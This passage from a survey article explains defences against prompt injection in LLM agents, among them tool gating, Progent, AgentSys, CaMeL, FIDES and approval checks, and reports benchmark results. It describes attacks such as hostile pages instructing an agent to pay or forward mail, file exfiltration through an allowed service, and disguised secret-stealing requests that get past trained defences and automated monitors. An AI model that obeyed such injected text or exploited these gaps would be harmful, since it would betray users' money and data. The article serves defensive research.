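2. It picks out the tools that could come next in that sequence.
3. It hides any risky tool whose required confirmation is missing.
4. If no tools are left, it offers the least risky one that could obtain the confirmation. If there isn't one, it asks for help.

The cost of a sequence is

number of steps + λ × total risk,

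where a low-risk tool counts as 0, a medium-risk one as 1 and a high-risk one as 4. The operator sets λ according to how much it wants to avoid risk. A single high-risk step costs 1 + 4λ, and three low-risk steps cost 3, so the safer route is cheaper whenever λ is above 0.5. At the default of 2, the costs are 9 and 3.

In the travel assistant, the payment tool would stay hidden while the model read hotel pages and appear only after the user had confirmed the booking. A hostile page could contain an instruction to pay someone, but the model would have no tool to carry it out. The confirmation must come from a trusted step, such as the user's own reply, and never from the text of a page or email.

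Iyer and Babu tested this on 182 simulated tasks with about 100 tools. Their agent was a simple program that obeyed a hostile instruction whenever it could see the necessary tool, so that they could measure the effect of hiding tools separately from any model's resistance. Every method in the table completed all the tasks.

| How the software chose which tools to show | Average number of risky tools visible per step | Attack success rate |
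|---|---|---|
| All tools | 26.00 | 100% |
| Ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% |
| Tools that could run at that point | 1.51 | 75% |
| Tools needed for the next step | 0.20 | 25% |
| Risk-aware causal gating | 0.18 | 0% |

Keyword matching hid about 90% of the risky tools but stopped no attacks, because the tool the attacker wanted was still visible. The last two methods left almost the same number of risky tools visible, but one allowed a quarter of attacks and the other allowed none. As with sources, the number of tools alone is a poor measure of the danger, because the danger also depends on which tools the agent can use and when.

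The researchers then repeated the comparison between the last two methods with seven real models. Every model called the risky tool in 25% of trials without the authorisation check and in none with it. But the tool was visible in exactly 25% of trials, so every model obeyed every time it could. That is surprising for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which resisted over 99% of the first false claims of authority in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests. A possible reason is that the test software forced models to choose a tool where possible, and the filter may have left only the dangerous one. The test with real models therefore adds little to the one with the simple program.

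The protection also works only if the confirmations are genuine. When hostile text could forge them, attacks succeeded 25% of the time, as often as without the check. Even when the confirmations are genuine, the method doesn't stop an attacker from misusing a tool once the software has revealed it, for example by changing who receives a payment. Iyer and Babu wrote the tasks, attacks and risk labels themselves, and acknowledge that the method still needs testing on an independent benchmark.

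### Permissions that change during a task

Often nobody knows at the start what a task will require. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email. The agent learns only after opening the email that it must summarise recent messages and post the summary to Slack. One of those messages might contain a hostile instruction to forward the whole inbox. The agent would then receive both the legitimate instructions and the hostile one by reading email.

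Progent checks each of the agent's tool calls against a set of rules before the call runs. The rules apply to the details of the call as well as the tool's name, so they could allow the travel assistant to pay only a particular hotel, and no more than €420. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and returns the reason, so the agent can try another way.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's request alone, before it has read anything untrusted. As the agent learns more, the model can propose changes. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, Progent accepts a new policy P′ automatically only when

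A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

meaning that the new policy allows nothing the old one didn't. A solver, a program that checks logical conditions, decides whether this is true. Limiting payments to one hotel passes the check, while adding permission to email a stranger doesn't and so needs approval. A hostile page may fool the model that proposes the rules, but it can't get past the solver. The agent's authority can therefore grow only if someone approves, or if the operator has set Progent to approve expansions automatically.

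In AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on ordinary work. In ASB, another test, it reduced the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. GPT-4o, which is now old, was both the agent and the model that wrote the rules. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, the rate on AgentDojo fell from 6.8% to 0.5%.

For these tests, Shi and colleagues had Progent approve every expansion, to represent a careless user, so the solver never blocked one and the protection came from the rules GPT-4o wrote. The initial rules alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Rejecting every expansion was the most secure automatic setting, and no attack succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion. This review took little effort because only 6% of changes were expansions. Work with less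 predictable needs would probably require more approvals.

### Writing the rules

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and because hostile tool results might cause an update to loosen the rules. The solver addresses the second criticism as long as someone reviews updates that loosen the rules, but it can't detect whether the original policy was too permissive.

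People often write broad permission rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of its coding agent had written a rule allowing some commands without a prompt. It puts the share who allowed any command at 5%, and the share whose rules were nearly as broad in practice at another 43%. Such rules spare the user interruptions but remove most of the protection.

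Having a language model write a new policy for each task avoids this temptation. Progent kept attack success below 5% on AgentDojo with every policy-writing model that Shi and colleagues tried. Most of its failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Rules written by people who knew the tools better stopped all of these attacks. An organisation can also set fixed limits that task-specific rules can't override. For example, it might forbid payments to new recipients and let the model decide the rest.

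### Tired approvers

Both the Rule of Two and Progent rely on someone to approve risky actions. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) recommends applying least privilege together with psychological acceptability, which means that a protection must be easy enough for people to use properly. Frequent approval prompts do not seem to meet this requirement.

Anthropic found that users approved 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those commands were probably safe, so it also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, which may have made them less careful.

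This greatly weakens a limit that depends on approval. In the earlier example, asking before any payment above €50 cut the expected loss from 10 cents a trip to 1 cent, assuming the user refused every fraudulent payment. If the user refuses only 13.6% of them, an attacker gains more by requesting the full €500, and the expected loss is about 8.6 cents. People may look more closely at a payment than at a line of code, but the limit protects the user well only if they read the prompts.

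One option is for an agent to ask for approval less often, and about larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users may have rejected some plans over quality rather than safety, but the rejections suggest that people read the plans.

Another approach is to let software make most of the decisions. Anthropic's auto mode uses a separate model to check each action. In the experiment, it blocked 937 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. OpenAI's coding agent has a similar automatic review. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, injection attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time without the review and 5.83% with it. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against Claude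 models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded with permission checks turned off, so the test gives little evidence of how much auto mode helped.

These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and an automatic check can also be fooled. Even after Apollo Research helped Anthropic strengthen auto mode, auto mode missed 7% of a set of attacks designed to defeat it. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wants more independent evidence that it stops injection. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause serious harm.

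### Misusing a permitted action

Even perfect rules must allow the agent to do its job, and an attacker can sometimes exploit the actions they allow. Shi and colleagues say that Progent does not protect against such attacks, including those that persuade an agent to prefer one product over other valid options. The false refund policy is an attack of this kind, because it leads the assistant to book the wrong hotel using its permission to book one within the budget.

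A list of approved destinations can have the same weakness. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could send data only to certain sites, but these included Anthropic's file service, where an attacker could also have an account. Willison reports that the security company PromptArmor extracted files by having Cowork send them to an account on that service that didn't belong to the user.

Narrower permissions can prevent some of this misuse. A rule that specified the account as well as the site would have blocked the Cowork attack. Tracking where data came from can also help a system decide where to allow that data to go. Willison also recommends giving coding agents credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that stolen credentials are worth little. For the travel assistant, a prepaid card holding €900 would similarly limit losses, and refundable bookings would let the user undo some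 mistakes.

None of these measures would help the assistant detect that the refund policy is false. If it believes the policy and books the room, the user can still lose the price of the room, but the hotel can't use the same mistake to reach the rest of the user's money or mail.

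## Limiting and isolating what the agent reads

Even with a cap on payments, a hostile page can influence the payments that the cap allows. Once the travel assistant has read the page, the text stays in its context and can affect every later choice. Developers can limit this influence by keeping some text away from the assistant, or by letting it use facts from pages it never reads. Either restriction may deprive the assistant of facts it needs.

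### Reading less

A developer could give the travel assistant a list of approved sources, such as the user's calendar, two airlines and one booking site. The assistant would never open the unfamiliar sites that add most to its exposure. But hotels would still write much of the text on the booking site, and the assistant would lose the guest reports that might contradict a false refund policy. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) considers a similar list for a coding agent and concludes that it would significantly limit the agent's usefulness.

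Developers can also limit the assistant to part of a source. To find a free afternoon, it needs the times of the user's calendar events but not their descriptions, which outsiders can write when they send invitations. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore suggest hiding the descriptions from a booking assistant. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) applies the same idea to tools in general. According to the paper, tools often return more than the agent needs, and planted instructions are often in the unneeded part. Its defence extracts only the required data and checks the format. A planted command can't pass the format check for a date or a price, but it might survive in a field that accepts ordinary sentences, such as a hotel's description of its rooms.

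Another option is to delete raw tool output once the agent has used it. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) argues that hostile text is more dangerous the longer it stays, because the model processes it again at every step. On AgentDojo tasks with four tool calls, attacks succeeded 60.53% of the time when the hostile text arrived with the first result, 15.38% with the second, 5.88% with the third and never with the fourth. Persistence may not explain the whole drop, because an attack usually needs a further tool call, so text that arrives with the last result has little chance of succeeding. Guo and colleagues deliberately varied the reading order and found that it made little difference.

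Deleting old output also doesn't protect the agent when it first reads that output. If the assistant immediately obeys an instruction on a hotel page, it will have forwarded the mail before the software removes the page.

### Short-lived readers

To deal with that first reading, Wen and colleagues give the job to a separate worker, a fresh copy of the model that exists only to process one tool result. Their system, AgentSys, handles each of the main agent's tool calls as follows:

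1. Before the tool runs, the main agent lists the fields it wants back and their types, such as a price as a number and "refundable" as yes or no.
2. The raw result goes to a worker, which sees neither the user's request nor the earlier conversation.
3. The worker fills in the fields, and the software discards the page.
4. If the worker's answer is in a valid format, the software adds it to the main agent's context.

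A worker may need further tools, for example to open a second page of room prices. Another model checks any of these calls that could change something, such as a call that sends a message. This model receives the user's request and the list of calls so far, but not the pages. If it rejects the call, the system removes from the result any passages that look like instructions, and the worker tries again, up to a fixed limit.

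The table shows the results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model.

| Set-up | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.54% | 30.66% |
| Checking and cleaning, without workers | 62.49% | 8.62% |
| Workers only | 56.10% | 2.19% |
| Full AgentSys | 64.36% | 0.78% |

The workers alone stopped most of the attacks, but the system completed fewer tasks. Adding the checks reversed that drop. The full system used about four times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

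The format check in the last step accepts any well-formed data object, so a text field can still contain a hostile sentence. Attackers who knew this raised the success rate to 1.43% with handwritten text and 2.06% with text that a model had refined over several attempts. In the banking tasks, the refined text succeeded 6.94% of the time.

AgentSys seems to help most on long tasks. Tasks with more than three tool calls contributed 24.58 percentage points to its completion rate, compared with 19.08 for the undefended agent. Shorter tasks contributed 39.78 points, compared with 44.46 for the undefended agent. The gain on long tasks fits Xia and colleagues' finding that agents search better after discarding old results, and suggests that developers don't always have to choose between accuracy and security.

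*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) proposes a simpler version for email. One agent reads the raw messages but can only store a structured summary, and a second agent acts on the summary without seeing the messages.

### Fixing the plan before reading

In AgentSys, the main agent still chooses each step after seeing what its workers return, so an attacker could influence that choice through a carefully worded field. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, prevents this by fixing the plan before any model reads a page. It builds on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison published in 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model plans and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools.

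Suppose the user asks the travel assistant to book the cheapest refundable hotel near the conference and email the details to a colleague, Maria. A system like CaMeL would work in these steps:

1. The privileged model writes a short program from the user's request alone. The program fetches the hotel pages, gets the price, distance and refund terms from each, picks the cheapest hotel that qualifies, pays for it, and emails Maria.
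2. Ordinary software runs the program. Whenever a step requires understanding a page, the software passes the page to the quarantined model.
3. The software stores each answer under a name, such as "price 2". The program can use the name, but the privileged model never sees the answer itself.
4. Each stored value carries labels that record where it came from and who may see it. A value calculated from several others inherits their labels.
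5. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels on the inputs against a policy. It might allow text from a hotel page in the body of Maria's email but not in the address line.

An instruction on a hotel page to forward the user's mail may well mislead the quarantined model, but that model can't send anything. The program has no step that forwards mail, and the page can't add one. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which gives computer-checked definitions of what such designs guarantee, likewise finds that an injection can't insert a tool call into a fixed plan but can corrupt an answer that a later step relies on.

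CaMeL needs labels as well as a fixed plan because a wrong answer from the quarantined model can still leak data. Suppose the plan is to answer a hotel's email using the user's private notes. Hostile text in the email could make the quarantined model copy the notes into the reply, which the agent would then send as planned. Labels prevent this because they record who may read the notes, and the hotel isn't included.

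Labels that follow only the data can miss information leaked by the program's choice of message. Suppose the program sends the hotel one standard message if the quarantined model answers yes and another if it answers no. A hostile page could make that answer depend on something in the user's notes. The hotel would then learn one fact about the notes by seeing which message it received, even though neither message contains any text from them.

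CaMeL's main drawback is that it completes fewer tasks. When Wen and colleagues ran it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, no attacks succeeded, but it completed 29.97% of tasks, compared with 63.54% for the undefended agent. It also used more than seven times as many tokens. Wen and colleagues were testing a rival to their own system, however. A small model may also write poor programs, so the drop in completed tasks might be smaller with a stronger model.

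Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how common and how costly attacks are. Suppose a completed task is worth €1 and one task in 1,000 contains an attack. Using CaMeL then loses about 34 cents of completed work per task, so to break even, the attacks it prevents would have to cost about €1,100 each. The loss wouldn't be justified for an assistant that can lose at most €500 in an attack, but it might be for one that handles company secrets.

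### Deciding which data the planner may use

A fixed program is one way to keep untrusted text from steering the agent. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents another, FIDES, in which the planner still chooses its steps one at a time. FIDES labels every piece of data and hides a value from the planner only if its label would make the planner's context less trusted or more confidential. For example, the planner might see the date of an email but only a placeholder for its text.

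The labels follow simple rules. When the agent combines two pieces of data, x and y,

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y), and

writers(x and y) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y).

When a document combines two pieces of data, only people allowed to read both can read the document, but anyone who could write either piece may have influenced it. For example, if the itinerary can go to Maria and the hotel but the passport number can go only to the hotel, a document containing both can go to the hotel but not to Maria.

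FIDES checks two main policies against these labels. The agent may take an important action only if trusted content led to that decision, and it may send information only to people allowed to read it. The planner can send questions about hidden text to a quarantined model. If the planner restricts the answer to yes or no, or to a short list of options, a policy can let the planner see it, because such an answer can't contain an instruction.

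Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. After they corrected wrongly scored cases, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks turned off. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against either agent. The checks were therefore essential, and hiding the data mattered mainly because it let the agent do more work without violating the policies. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked.

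| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered much of the task completion lost to the checks, except in travel. The travel policies let many tools act on untrusted content as long as nothing private leaked, so the ordinary agent completed as many tasks with the checks as without them. FIDES did worse because GPT-4o often mishandled the placeholders. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Agents isolated in this way may therefore lose far fewer task completions as models improve, and both of these models are now old.

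*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) describes a system that also hides untrusted data behind placeholders, but asks the user in cases where FIDES would block an action. A trusted agent has the user's full permissions, and an untrusted agent with few permissions reads the untrusted data. If the trusted agent tries to use hidden data in an action that the untrusted agent couldn't take, the software shows the user the data, where it came from, and how the agent would use it. This check covers planted falsehoods as well as instructions. For example, a hotel's false claim would trigger an alert if the assistant tried to copy it into an email to Maria.

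With GPT-4o on a modified AgentDojo, an ordinary agent completed 81.44% of tasks, but only 12.37% without also falling for an attack. With Prompt Flow Integrity, the agent completed 61.86%, and no attacks succeeded. However, Kim and colleagues count an attack as failed whenever the user receives an alert, because the user might refuse. Anthropic's testers rarely refused even clearly dangerous commands. Alerts that show the source of the data may work better, and there were only 1.49 of them per task, compared with 4.11 if the software had asked about every tool call. But the true success rate of attacks depends on how users respond, which the study didn't measure.

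The system also took 63% longer than the ordinary agent and used 91% more tokens. It failed 108 tasks that the ordinary agent completed, about three-quarters of them because the trusted agent misused placeholders or asked the untrusted agent a badly formed question. Costa and colleagues found much the same weakness.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six designs of this kind, including the dual LLM pattern, but give no success or completion rates. Each design must keep untrusted input from triggering a harmful action after the agent has read it. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend building agents for particular jobs. By that reasoning, a travel assistant is easier to protect than a general-purpose one because its developer can predict most of its plans.

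### Separation compared with training

Training a model to ignore hostile instructions would be simpler than restricting what it reads, but the model may still follow instructions that look like part of its task. *The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) compared this approach with separation, using an agent that held a made-up secret and read a page designed to steal it. GPT-4o never leaked the secret when the page asked for it openly. When the page presented the request as a routine part of the task, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40% of trials on average, and in every trial with the most effective wordings.

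They then tested defences on Llama 3.1 8B against the disguised requests:

| Defence | Secret stolen |
|---|---|
| None | 21.2% |
| Untrusted text in its own input channel | 38.8% |
| SecAlign, a version trained to resist injection | 32.5% |
| List of allowed destinations | 0% |
| Separate planner and reader | 0% |

Rahman and Kim warn against ranking the first three, because each figure comes from a single run and identical set-ups sometimes gave quite different results. SecAlign stopped all 20 attempts with a standard injection, so its failure here wasn't due to a faulty installation. It had learned to resist that kind of attack but didn't generalise to this one.

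The two results are zero because the allowed list blocks every unlisted destination, whatever the message contains, and the reader can't reveal a secret it doesn't have. In the travel assistant, the model that reads hotel pages should therefore never hold the user's passport number. Software can add the number to the booking form later. An allowed list would suit emails to known colleagues but not bookings, because each trip may involve a hotel the assistant hasn't dealt with before.

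The planner-reader split kept 90% of the agent's usefulness, but that figure comes from nine successes in ten runs, which is consistent with a true rate from about 60% to 98%. The agent also only had to summarise a page in one step, so nothing on the page could change what it needed to do next. Rahman and Kim describe this as the favourable case for the design.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

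Costa and colleagues give an exact definition of the friendly case. Let d be what the sources contain, and S(d) the set of action sequences that would complete the task given those contents. The task is data-independent if

⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible d,

meaning that at least one sequence works whatever the sources contain. An assistant asked to summarise the organiser's email and send the summary to Maria can follow the same steps for any email. An assistant asked to do whatever the organiser's email requires can't, because one email may call for a payment and another for a form.

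*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that the tasks in current tests are mostly static. By its count, the right steps depend on the data in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, and over 40% of its banking and Slack tasks. An agent can therefore score well on these tests by following its first plan and ignoring every instruction it reads, even if that would make it useless in other work.

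*AgentDyn* (2026) sets 60 tasks that require the agent to adapt its plan to what it finds. They involve GitHub, shopping and daily life, and there are 560 combinations of task and attack. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), which reuses these tasks, *AgentDyn* found that CaMeL completed none of them with any model. No attacks succeeded either, but the same would be true of an agent that did nothing.

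CaMeL did badly in this test, but the result probably overstates how much isolation hurts task completion in general. CaMeL needs extensive policies for each new set of tools, and AutoDojo left it out of its own tests for that reason. AutoDojo classifies 18 of the 60 tasks as fully specified by the user's request. A fixed plan should have had a reasonable chance of completing some of those, so missing policies or badly written programs may explain part of the failure. In another 30 tasks, the user leaves out a detail. The remaining 12 are the hardest to reconcile with a fixed plan because the choice of action itself is open.

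*AgentSecBench* (2026) could help show why a defence works. It pairs each attack with a harmless run and records whether the defence removed the forbidden content or tool before the model produced its output. A developer can then tell whether isolation prevented the attack or the model resisted it. But *AgentSecBench* measures usefulness by looking for expected terms, which is too crude to show whether an agent has finished an open-ended job.

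### False facts in a correct plan

None of these designs checks whether a hotel's claims are true. If the hotel falsely promises a 90% refund, an uncompromised worker will report "refund: 90%", the format will be valid, and the program will pick that hotel exactly as the user asked. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. Hostile text in the calendar can't change who receives the email, but it can change the email's contents.

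Short answers limit an attacker's commands more than they limit the damage. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and ten of them allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, far too few for a detailed instruction. But choosing between two hotels takes only one bit, so if the wrong choice costs €300, a single false "yes" can cause the whole loss.

A false source is hard to outvote mainly because one model normally reads all the sources, and isolation removes that obstacle. Separate workers can each return the refund terms from one source, and ordinary software can compare them, much as Xiang and colleagues' RobustRAG does with groups of passages. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a similar method for product reviews, in which a model scores each review separately on fixed points and software adds up the scores. A dishonest reviewer could then gain no more by planting an instruction than by writing an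 ordinary glowing review.

The designs also rely on the planner's own inputs being safe. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that systems like CaMeL and FIDES treat the user, the planner's model and the tools as trusted. Costa and colleagues include tool descriptions among the trusted inputs. Yet in Guo and colleagues' tests, hostile text was more effective in a tool's description than in any file. An add-on from a stranger could therefore put instructions directly into the planner's context, so the developer still has to vet what the user installs.

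### Which uses of context survive

The travel assistant uses outside text in many ways, and isolation affects them differently.

| Use of outside text | Example | When the planner can't read the text |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a fact | The price of a room | Still possible, though the fact may be false |
| Comparing sources on set points | Refund terms on three sites | Still possible, and safer with separate readers |
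| Summarising for the user | What guests say about a hotel | Still possible, though an attacker may distort the summary |
| Choosing between prepared steps | Taking the train if no flight fits the budget | Possible if the plan includes both steps |
| Learning from trusted records | The user's past bookings | Unaffected, because the planner may read them |
| Following instructions in a document | Steps for registering at the conference | Lost, unless the user approves or the plan lists the allowed steps |
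| Noticing something nobody asked about | A notice that the hotel's lift is broken | Mostly lost |

Many of the banking tasks in AgentDojo ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocked most of the resulting actions, as its policies intended. Kim and colleagues let the agent treat outside text as instructions if the user approves, which makes such tasks possible again but relies on the user's judgement. Costa and colleagues suggest having the quarantined model choose from a fixed list of actions. For the conference, the list might contain registering, sending an arrival time and doing nothing. A false email could then trigger one of these actions at the wrong time but couldn't add a new one to the list.

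It is hard to predict everything an agent will need to read. In one of Costa and colleagues' banking tasks, the user wanted the password changed if any transaction looked suspicious. The software had hidden one transaction's description, so the agent relied on the visible details and changed the password because an amount was high. The test counted this as a success, but the hidden text might have shown that the payment was routine.

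A planner that must choose its questions in advance will receive answers only to those questions. Wen and colleagues recognise that this is difficult in exploratory work. In Tang and colleagues' larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol missed most of what it needed when it had to ask for each fact. For example, an assistant that reads a whole hotel page may notice that the lift is broken, but one isolated from the page will book the room for a user in a wheelchair unless its plan included a question about access.
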